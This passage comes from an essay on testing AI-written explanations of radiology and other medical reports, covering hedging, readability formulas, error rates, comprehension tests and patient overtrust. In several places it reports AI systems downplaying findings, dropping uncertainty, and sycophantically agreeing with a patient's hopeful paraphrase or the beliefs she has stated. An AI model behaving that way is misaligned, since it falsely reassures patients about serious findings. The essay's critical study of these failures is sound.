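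A precise number can also mislead. A patient who reads "5.3%" may think that somebody measured her risk to a tenth of a percent, although the figure depends on her doctor's rough guess. It is more honest to write "about 5 in 100."

### The confidence that readers infer

Patients usually get no confidence score, so they judge a chatbot's reliability from how it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works. They took a model's internal confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer. Then they showed 301 Americans questions and the model's explanations, without that probability, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, both now very old, answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

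People were generally more confident in the answers to the exam questions than the models' accuracy justified. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

That can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one 59 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Very little of the useful information in the model's internal confidence reached the readers.

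A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose clearly with each step. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. A medical AI system that adds three paragraphs of background about lung nodules may therefore seem more trustworthy without being any more accurate.

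The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when that confidence was low. For this estimate, they kept only the ratings in which the wording already matched the confidence. Readers' confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Patients are in a similar position, but they can call a doctor.

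This is good evidence that plain phrases can convey a model's confidence to a reader. But the participants had nothing at stake. Someone who desperately hopes a nodule is harmless may overlook "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues also tested only uncertainty about the model's answer, so we can't assume that people would interpret uncertainty about their own prognosis equally well.

### When hedging makes warnings useless

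"I am not sure" worked in that analysis because it appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. If a system added it to every answer, patients could not use it to identify the less reliable ones.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. These invented figures compare three ways of hedging:

| Which answers the system hedges | Wrong among hedged answers | Wrong among the rest |
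|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10% | – |
| 90% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones | 14% | 3% |
| 50% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones | 53% | 6% |

The system that hedges 90% of the wrong answers lets few errors through without a warning, which might appeal to a nervous developer. But it hedges 630 answers in total, and a patient who checks them with a doctor will find that six out of seven were correct. She may soon stop checking. The more selective system leaves 50 errors without a warning, which is a serious drawback, but most of its warnings are on wrong answers. Which system is better depends on how patients respond to repeated warnings. An experiment in which each person rated 40 answers in one sitting can't show how they would respond after a year of daily use.

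Hedging also does harm when it lands on the wrong part of an explanation. A system might tell the woman with the new lung nodule:

> I'm only an AI and could be mistaken, but this may possibly be something your doctor might want to look into.

The radiologist was unsure whether the nodule was cancer but clearly recommended a tissue sample. The system's explanation makes the recommendation sound doubtful and doesn't mention cancer. A better version would state the recommendation plainly and express doubt only about whether the nodule is cancer. If the system also left out the general disclaimer, the patient would be more likely to notice when it had a specific doubt, such as when part of the uploaded report was unreadable.

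## Testing whether the explanation is accurate and the patient understood it

Moving a hedge from one sentence to another may make an explanation more honest, but a developer can't be sure without testing it. Researchers test explanations in several ways, from formulas that count syllables to trials that record people's decisions. Simple tests are much more common than informative ones, and a misleadingly reassuring explanation can pass nearly all of the simple ones.

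### Readability formulas

Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, reviewed 38 studies in which AI systems, nearly all of them language models, rewrote radiology reports for patients. Half of these studies scored the texts with readability formulas. A common one is the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

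$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"Your scan shows no sign of cancer" and "Your scan shows a sign of cancer" both score 0.6 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level formula, because they have the same number of words and syllables. A less honest text can even score closer to the target grade. "The spot looks worrying enough that the radiologist recommends a tissue sample" scores 11.7, so a developer aiming for grade 6 could get closer by cutting that sentence, even though it is the one the patient most needs.

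In the review, the average reading grade level of CT reports fell from 13.4 to 7.3 after rewriting, which probably makes them accessible to many more people. But Alabed and colleagues warn that abbreviations and odd punctuation make readability scores unstable for radiology reports, and that writers can game the formulas. The rewritten reports were also often longer than the originals because the models added definitions and analogies.

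### Comparing the explanation with the report

Clinicians can catch a false "no sign of cancer" by comparing the explanation with the original report. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, clinicians rated the rewritten reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They gave lower ratings for suitability for release to patients (3.93) and for the statement that a text had no potential for harm (3.79). These averages come from different sets of studies, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a clinician can think, without contradiction, that every sentence in a summary is accurate and that the whole could mislead someone.

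An average rating also hides rare, serious failures. Suppose clinicians rate 97 summaries 4.5 and rate three others 1 because they leave out a probable cancer. The average is still 4.4.

Counting errors is more informative. Across 13 studies, 7.2% of rewritten reports contained an error, such as a wrong, missing or invented finding. Two studies counted clinically significant errors, meaning ones that could change the apparent diagnosis or how serious it seems. They found 38 in 4,037 reports, a pooled rate of 0.9% (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.5%).

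At these rates, a hospital that released 100,000 rewritten reports a year without checking them would send out about 7,200 that contained an error. About 900 (range 600 to 1,500), or two to three a day, would have a clinically significant error. The range accounts only for chance, so a particular hospital could fall well outside it. Of the 38 studies, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, none of them current, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The rate doesn't distinguish errors that falsely reassure patients from errors that falsely alarm them.

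The risk may also differ between patients. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 reports contain a serious finding, and half of the 900 significant errors occur in explanations of those reports. Then 4.5% of patients with a serious finding get an explanation with a significant error, compared with 0.5% of other patients. These proportions are invented, but a hospital that published only the overall rate of 0.9% would hide any such difference.

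Having a doctor check each text for one minute would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If the checks caught two thirds of the significant errors, 300 would remain. That rate may be optimistic for fluent text, since the radiologists in the study by Shin and colleagues at first overlooked a serious error.

Releasing only the original reports isn't safe either, since patients misread those too. A fair evaluation would compare how many patients the rewritten texts mislead with how many they save from a misunderstanding. Counts alone would slightly overrate the AI system, though, because patients who can't follow a radiology report usually know it and may ask for help, while those who have read a clear but wrong explanation have no reason to ask.

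### Omissions and softened wording

A checklist is the simplest way to look for omissions. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, had GPT-4 simplify five German documents: an MRI report, a CT report, an operation report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. They listed the medical content of each original, compared ten simplified versions of it with the list, and found no omissions in any of the 50 versions.

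Even when a summary includes a finding, it can understate its importance. Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, asked four neuroradiologists to compare 30 reports with summaries that ChatGPT had written in October 2023. (This appears to be the Colorado study that WBHM described.) In 5% of their 120 judgements, the radiologists thought that relevant information was missing, in 18% that the summary played down an important finding, and in 12% that it overemphasised a minor one.

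The radiologists objected, for example, to a summary that called a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck". Another summary described a brain volume at the 6th percentile as "a bit below average", although about 94 in 100 comparable people have a larger one. Both summaries would probably have passed a checklist. The ChatGPT prompt included an instruction to represent severity "without downplaying or exaggerating", so an instruction alone doesn't prevent downplaying.

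The same prompt told ChatGPT to include next steps only if it was "highly confident" that they were appropriate. This could lead a model to leave out a biopsy that the radiologist had recommended. It would be safer to tell the model to include every recommendation in the report and say who made it. Some patients wanted more specific advice about follow-up, while radiologists thought that some of the follow-up the summaries recommended was unnecessary.

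Models can also drop the uncertainty from a report. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Berigan and colleagues in which staff had to substantially edit 80% of the summaries to remove speculative or overconfident statements. Patients waited a median of about three to four days for the corrected texts. In observational studies, staff changed fewer than 10% of summaries. The trial used Bard, an early Google chatbot, which may explain part of the difference, but the trial's staff may also have checked the summaries more carefully.

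Comparing an explanation with the original report is a sufficient test only if the report states its findings plainly. Alabed and colleagues note that a radiologist who expects the patient to read the report might avoid the word "cancer" and just recommend discussing the case at a multidisciplinary team meeting. An AI system could faithfully translate this as "Your doctors will meet to talk about your scan", but the patient would not learn that the scan may show cancer, which a doctor would infer from the recommendation. The clinician who judges the explanation therefore has to compare it with what the report would mean to another doctor.

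### When the record itself is wrong

A faithful explanation of a wrong record will also be wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* by inserting one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. In one example, reported in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". The researchers also used health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved.

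Accounts of the study's size differ. HLTH reports more than a million prompts and nine models, but *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a scholarly article that cites the study, reports 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. Most of the other accounts, including one from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, give the same figures as the article.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that language models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, says that what matters for the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

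The researchers tested whether models could detect false advice and recognise faulty arguments for it. Writing a patient-friendly version of the note is a slightly different task, which gives a model even less reason to check the content. A clinician who only compared the explanation with the note would rate "drink cold milk" as fully accurate.

However, letting a system silently correct the record would be risky. Doctors sometimes have good reasons for unusual instructions, and a patient who hears that her discharge note is wrong may stop a treatment she needs. The system could report what the note says, explain that the advice is unusual for her condition, and tell her to check with the ward before following it. A test with planted errors should therefore include some unusual but correct instructions, so that a system that objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score.

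### Readers' ratings of clarity

The people who will use an explanation can rate it themselves. In their review, Alabed and colleagues pooled ratings of how well patients and other lay readers thought they understood the reports. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.16 for the originals and 4.04 for the rewritten versions, which they describe as an 87% improvement.

The 87% improvement depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the same five boxes had run from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 1.16 and 3.04, an improvement of 162%. The result is better described as readers moving up about two boxes out of five, which is a large change. None of these figures shows how much more patients understood, because the researchers did not measure what patients knew.

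*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, randomly giving 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area either a conventional brain MRI report or a version simplified by GPT-4o and checked by two radiologists. The fictitious report described a probable meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain, usually benign), signs of an old stroke and several minor findings. Participants didn't know that AI was involved, so their opinions of AI couldn't affect the ratings. Those given the simplified version rated it 4.21 out of 5 for overall impression and 4.00 for clarity and structure, while those given the conventional report rated it 2.05 and 2.17.

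The study did not test readers' comprehension, and one of its scales could reward misleading reassurance. The score for "tone and trust" went down when readers said they felt uncertain after reading. A report that honestly leaves a question open should make readers uncertain about it. If the model had turned "consistent with a meningioma" into "a harmless growth", readers might have felt less uncertain and given it a better score.

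The conventional report was also a weak comparison, because radiologists write such reports for doctors. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rewrote manufacturers' explanations of software treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence. Each of the 1,000 Korean participants read either an original or a simplified text. For insomnia, perceived understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the simplified text, and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. This gain is far smaller than the one for radiology reports, probably in part because the originals were already meant for patients. Comparing an accurate plain text with a softened one would be an even harder test, and readers could easily rate the softened text higher.

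*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for two German trials that use ratings in real consultations. AI-INFOCARE is for neurosurgery outpatients who are about to discuss treatment, and AI-MEDTALK is for inpatients going home after surgery. Each trial aims to randomise 300 adults. Half get a plain-language version of their referral or discharge document before they see the doctor, and the rest get usual care. A system based on Claude writes the text, and staff check it against the original. The team planned to publish results in summer 2026.

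These patients will read about their own illness, which is a big improvement on reading about a fictitious meningioma. But the main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. Only one question measures understanding, and it asks patients to rate their own. Patients can usually tell which group they are in, and one investigator is affiliated with the company that developed the system.

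The trials' safety rules are also more likely to detect distress than false reassurance. Staff must record an adverse event if a summary distresses a patient enough to require unplanned support, if they find a clinically relevant inaccuracy, or if someone complains. If a patient is wrongly reassured, staff don't have to record it unless someone spots an error in the summary. Doctors can also exclude patients with extreme anxiety, who may be the most prone to false alarm.

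### When confidence rises faster than understanding

Perceived understanding is how well readers say they understood a text, and objective understanding is how well they answer questions about it or act on it. Sunshine and colleagues measured both to some extent with four volunteers from a hospital's patient advisory council, who each read the original reports and then the summaries. The share of responses expressing confidence in understanding rose from 26% for the reports to 98% for the summaries.

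The researchers also asked the patients what the radiologist's main point was and compared their answers with the radiologists' own. Agreement rose by 14 percentage points, from 60% to 74%, while confidence rose by 72 points.

Patients seem to have underestimated how well they understood the original reports, but they overestimated how well they understood the summaries. All but two responses to the summaries were confident, yet 32 missed the main point, so at least 30, about a quarter of the total, were both confident and wrong. In 6% of cases, patients gave a worse answer after reading the summary.

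Four people are far too few to show how patients in general would respond. The patients also read the summary second, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same case twice. And picking out the main point is hard, since two radiologists may disagree about it. Even with these limitations, the 98% measures confidence, and a hospital would be wrong to quote it as a measure of understanding. The parents who rated summaries of paediatric heart notes more highly than physicians did could have been overconfident in the same way.

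### Questions about the content

Asking readers questions and marking their answers gives much better evidence of understanding. Naidu and colleagues found only one randomised radiology trial that had tested patients' comprehension directly, by Berigan and colleagues. In that trial, patients understood more with the summaries, but staff had heavily edited most of the summaries, so some of the improvement is due to the editing.

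In a larger experiment, Stephan and colleagues randomly assigned 576 people without medical training to read one of the five German documents, in either the original or a simplified version, and then answer multiple-choice questions. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Document | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| Operation report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
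| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average | 62.2% | 82.2% |

This is the best evidence so far that simplified records improve objective understanding. The gains are large for four of the five documents, but the gain for the pathology report could be due to chance. That is worrying because many people learn whether they have cancer from a pathology report, and readers of the simplified version still got nearly four in ten answers wrong.

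The experiment used only one document of each type, so the pathology result may reflect an unusually difficult report. The researchers also chose simplified versions they had confirmed to be complete. The experiment therefore shows what a good explanation can do, but not how often a model produces one. About a quarter of the participants didn't finish the comprehension questions, and nobody was reading about their own illness.

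A misleadingly reassuring explanation can pass a content test if the questions are about the wrong things. A woman who reads a softened account of a lung nodule can correctly answer which organ the scan covered, how large the spot is and whether it is new, and still think the biopsy is optional. The questions have to cover what she might get dangerously wrong. The test's author should write them from the original record, because questions based on the explanation can't detect what it leaves out.

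Multiple-choice questions have their own weakness, because they show readers possibilities they may not have considered. Someone who has never thought of cancer may pick it after seeing it on a list. Stephan and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can miss deeper understanding, and suggest also using interviews and open questions.

### Teach-back

Teach-back means asking patients to say in their own words what they were told, then correcting any misunderstandings and asking again. Clinicians usually present it as a check on their own explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel tested. A nurse might say, "I want to be sure I explained this clearly. How would you tell your sister what the scan found and what happens next?"

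Suppose the patient with the lung nodule answers, "They saw a little spot and want another picture to be on the safe side." The answer leaves out cancer and the tissue sample, so the nurse explains both again and repeats the question. If the patient instead says, "I've got lung cancer," the nurse can correct that. Teach-back is a better test of what the patient understood because no list of options prompts the answer.

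Teach-back also teaches the patient, which complicates its use as a test. After enough rounds nearly everybody gives the right answer, so a hospital that records only the last attempt will conclude that every explanation works. The first attempt measures how well the explanation worked. Asking again a few days later would show whether the patient remembered the correction or had only repeated the nurse's words.

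An AI system can run teach-back in a chat by asking patients to explain the information in their own words, but it may mark their answers badly. If it compares an answer with its own softened explanation, it would accept "another picture to be on the safe side" as correct, even though the answer repeats the softening. A system prone to sycophancy could also reply "Exactly!" to a paraphrase that reflects what the patient hopes rather than what the explanation said. The system should mark answers against a list of key points from the original medical report, and a clinician should check a sample of its marking.

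A patient who answers correctly may still not believe the answer. For example, a man may accurately report that his oncologist says chemotherapy can't cure him, but privately expect to be the exception. Asking what he plans to do often reveals more about his beliefs than asking him to repeat the facts.

### What people decide after talking to a model

The largest test of decisions is an Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In it, 1,298 UK adults imagined being the patient in invented medical scenarios, such as having a persistent headache. They chose a response on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that can search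 the web), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control, used a search engine or trusted websites.

Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose equally well, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

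In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. This is well below 94.9%, so something was already going wrong before the model answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never supplied it.

About as much was lost again when the models replied and users chose their answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34% of those were right. Users had to choose among them and did so poorly. Only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were right, barely better than the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

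Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, so using a model didn't eliminate false reassurance, though it didn't clearly increase it.

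Exam results and simulated patients would not have revealed any of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments on sycophancy in which a model plays the patient.

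The trial bears only indirectly on explaining a known diagnosis. Its participants used models from 2024 to interpret hypothetical symptoms, and they had no test report. A patient who pastes in a complete scan report avoids much of the difficulty of describing her problem, but she still has to make sense of the reply. If the reply mentions a scar, an infection and a tumour without indicating which one concerns the radiologist, she has to choose among them, a task the Oxford participants handled badly.

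### Whether patients get the care they need

The most convincing test would follow real patients to see whether they had a recommended biopsy on time, went to an emergency department unnecessarily, or spent weeks worrying about a cyst. None of the studies reviewed by Alabed and colleagues evaluated rewritten reports in real-world use.

Trials that compare accurate explanations with softened ones need many patients. Suppose 80% of people with a suspicious nodule get their follow-up on time after an accurate explanation, and 75% do after a softened one. A trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only patients with a suspicious nodule could take part, which excludes most people who have scans.

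Misleading reassurance can pass even this test. Many suspicious spots turn out to be harmless, so a patient who was wrongly told not to worry about one will often do as well as a patient who was told the truth. A good clinic will also call patients who miss their appointments, and this may bring back enough of them to hide the effect of a bad explanation. So researchers should measure what patients believe before the clinic calls them, as well as measuring outcomes.

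### A sample test for one scan report

The invented scan report from the beginning, with its suspicious lung nodule and probable liver cyst, is a convenient example. A reader who has seen only the explanation could answer these questions in this order:

| Question | What the report supports | Too hopeful | Too worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| In your own words, what did the scan find and what happens next? | A new lung spot that may be cancer and needs more tests | "A small spot, nothing much" | "I have cancer" |
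| It is Friday evening and you feel well. What will you do? | Call the ordering doctor on Monday | Wait for the next routine visit | Go to an emergency department tonight |
| What concerns the radiologist most about the lung spot? | That it could be a lung cancer | A scar or an old infection | A cancer that has already spread |
| Has the scan settled whether it is cancer? | No, a tissue sample is needed | Yes, it isn't | Yes, it is |
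| What is the spot in the liver? | Probably a cyst, but too small to be sure | Definitely harmless | Probably cancer |
| Of 100 people with this report, how many have lung cancer? | A number within the range that several radiologists give | A lower number | A higher number |

The open questions come first so that the later questions don't give away the answers. Each later question should also include the option "The explanation didn't tell me". A reader who chooses it has found an omission and knows that she needs to ask, which is much safer than being confident in a wrong answer.

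The softly worded explanation of this report, which made the follow-up sound like a formality, would pass a readability formula. It might also pass a hurried clinician's check, because it mentions both the finding and the follow-up. But its readers would probably answer the third question incorrectly, and many would put off the call. The version that raised a false alarm about cancer spreading to the liver would lead readers to make the opposite mistakes.

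Evaluators need to count overly hopeful and overly worried readers separately. If 20 readers out of 100 are much too hopeful and 20 are much too worried, the group's average estimate of the cancer risk could still be exactly right. Testing the same system on a harmless report also helps, such as one about a tiny smooth nodule that hasn't changed in years. Otherwise, a system that urges everyone to have a biopsy would score very well.

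Volunteers can answer all six questions about an invented report. A real patient might first learn that she has cancer from the question about 100 people with lung cancer, and she may not want a number. She could answer only the two open questions, with a clinician ready to correct any misunderstanding.

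## When patients trust an AI explanation too much or too little

A patient who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to rely on it. Warranted trust rises and falls with accuracy, so that she follows correct explanations and rejects wrong ones. Overtrust means relying on an explanation more than its accuracy justifies, which can leave her falsely reassured or falsely alarmed. Too little trust also does harm, for instance if she ignores a correct explanation of why she needs a biopsy.

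Surveys often ask people how much they trust a system and then average the answers. That average doesn't measure whether the trust is warranted. In an invented example, two groups of readers each get 100 explanations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscerning readers | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Discerning readers | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

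If two groups of readers each see 100 AI explanations, 80 of them right, and each group follows 80, they might well report the same level of trust. But the undiscerning readers follow 80% of the explanations whether they are right or wrong, while the discerning readers follow 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The gap between the rates for right and wrong explanations, which is 0 points for the undiscerning readers and 75 for the discerning ones, is a much better measure than reported trust. If a hospital persuaded the undiscerning readers to follow 90% of explanations, they would accept eight more right ones and two more wrong ones, and the gap would still be zero.

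### Whether readers can tell a good answer from a bad one

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians sorted 56% of the AI answers into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

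In one experiment, 98 lay people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer, and did no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their average trust in the three groups, in the same order, was 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. Readers therefore noticed some difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, but far too little to protect them from the inaccurate ones.

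The physicians' grading makes the overtrust look somewhat worse than it was. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of the "inaccurate" answers that readers accepted may have been reasonable. The readers were not reading about their own illnesses, and the doctors' answers were hasty forum replies, some with typing errors, which probably lowered their ratings.

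### What happens when a label says that AI wrote the text

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to questions about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told some participants that a physician had written the answers, others that an AI system had, and the rest that a physician and AI had worked together. (The last description was true of all the answers.)

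People who believed that a physician alone had written the advice found it more reliable and empathetic. In the second of the two studies, they were also more willing to follow it. These effects were small. A randomly chosen person from the physician group would rate the advice as more reliable than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Adding a physician to the AI label didn't help, which is discouraging for hospitals whose clinicians check AI drafts.

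Reis and colleagues regard this as a bias to counteract, and in their experiment it was one, because a physician had checked every answer for accuracy. In everyday use, though, knowing that AI wrote an answer can be a good reason for caution. Since the experiment included no wrong answers, it can't show whether the label helps people catch errors.

Shekar and colleagues included inaccurate answers in a labelling experiment with 100 people. Readers trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor than when it mentioned AI. For inaccurate answers, the label made no detectable difference. If this pattern is real, an honest label reduces trust only in accurate answers. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on inaccurate answers.

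A label that reduces trust in all answers equally makes readers reject right explanations as well as wrong ones. Suppose readers who cannot tell the two apart see 100 explanations, 80 of them right, and the label makes them follow 70% instead of 80%. They would reject two more wrong explanations and eight more right ones. The label is worthwhile only if following a wrong explanation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

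Patients might react differently to a message from their own clinic. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies written by either GPT-3.5 or physicians to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Regardless of its real author, each reply came with a statement crediting AI, a statement crediting the clinician, or no statement.

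On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with clinicians' replies and felt 0.43 points more cared for. Telling them that AI was the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming the clinician. The two effects seemed independent, so an honestly labeled AI reply should still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a clinician's own reply. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, readers were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest for information.

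Replies with no statement of authorship scored about as well as those that named the clinician, which suggests that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. A hospital that sends unlabelled AI drafts benefits from that mistake. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied. Of the five disclosures that participants ranked, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That sentence is rather misleading if an AI system wrote the whole message and the doctor skimmed it.

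Doctors have a reason not to tell patients that they use AI, and California's labelling law lets them leave it out of messages they have reviewed. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less trustworthy if told that the physician used AI, even for paperwork (3.66 points, compared with 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned).

People can overtrust AI text when it is unlabelled and distrust it when it is labelled, because in both cases they can't check the content. Without a label, they judge the text by how clear and complete it seems, and language models write clearly whether or not they are right. In Shekar and colleagues' study, readers said they understood even the inaccurate AI answers better than the doctors' answers. With a label, people also go by their opinion of AI in general, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is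 correct. Even professionals rely on such clues. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed the authorship of psychological advice at about chance level, but preferred the advice they believed an expert had written.

People who open a chatbot know that an AI will answer and have decided that it's worth asking. The participants in these experiments didn't make that choice, so the results probably understate how much regular users trust what they read. A KFF poll mentioned in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) found that people who used AI more were more likely to trust it.

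### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of skin to test whether the reasons an AI system gives help people spot its mistakes. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

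The researchers asked 623 lay people whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They chose ten photographs that an AI image classifier labelled correctly and two that it labelled incorrectly. Some people saw only the label and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the label, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without AI.

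| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. They still raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for the verdict alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size but the AI was right less than about 61% of the time, people given written explanations would do worse than people with no AI. An AI system could be well above that level for ordinary moles and below it for unusual ones.

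Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms, though it also caused some. When it mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V gave a reason: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a lay reader doesn't know how much weight to give it. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

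The difference between the formats is less certain than the table suggests. Their overall effects on accuracy did not differ significantly, and the extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was barely statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's verdict alone raised this by 25.8 points and a verdict with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong verdicts barely affected accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' expertise. However, physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, so this test could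 hardly have detected much harm. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

Physicians were less independent if they saw the AI's answer first. With written explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in this order, although average final accuracy across all the formats didn't depend on the order. Explanations can also help doctors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' radiology diagnoses by 7.2% compared with AI output without an explanation.

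Explaining a test result differs from diagnosing a mole in ways that could reduce or increase overtrust. A patient with a scan report already has a radiologist's finding, so the AI system doesn't have to discover the disease, and a doctor can compare its explanation with the report. But its likely errors are omissions and soft wording, which are harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis. The patient also has much more at stake than a volunteer looking at a stranger's skin. The experiment is good evidence that fluent reasons can mislead people who can't check them, but these differences mean its percentages don't apply to explanations of scan reports.

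The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This remedy doesn't transfer easily to patients either. If a patient first told a chatbot what she thought her scan meant, its explanation might repeat her view, because models' answers often shift toward beliefs the user has stated.

### A clinic study with real patients

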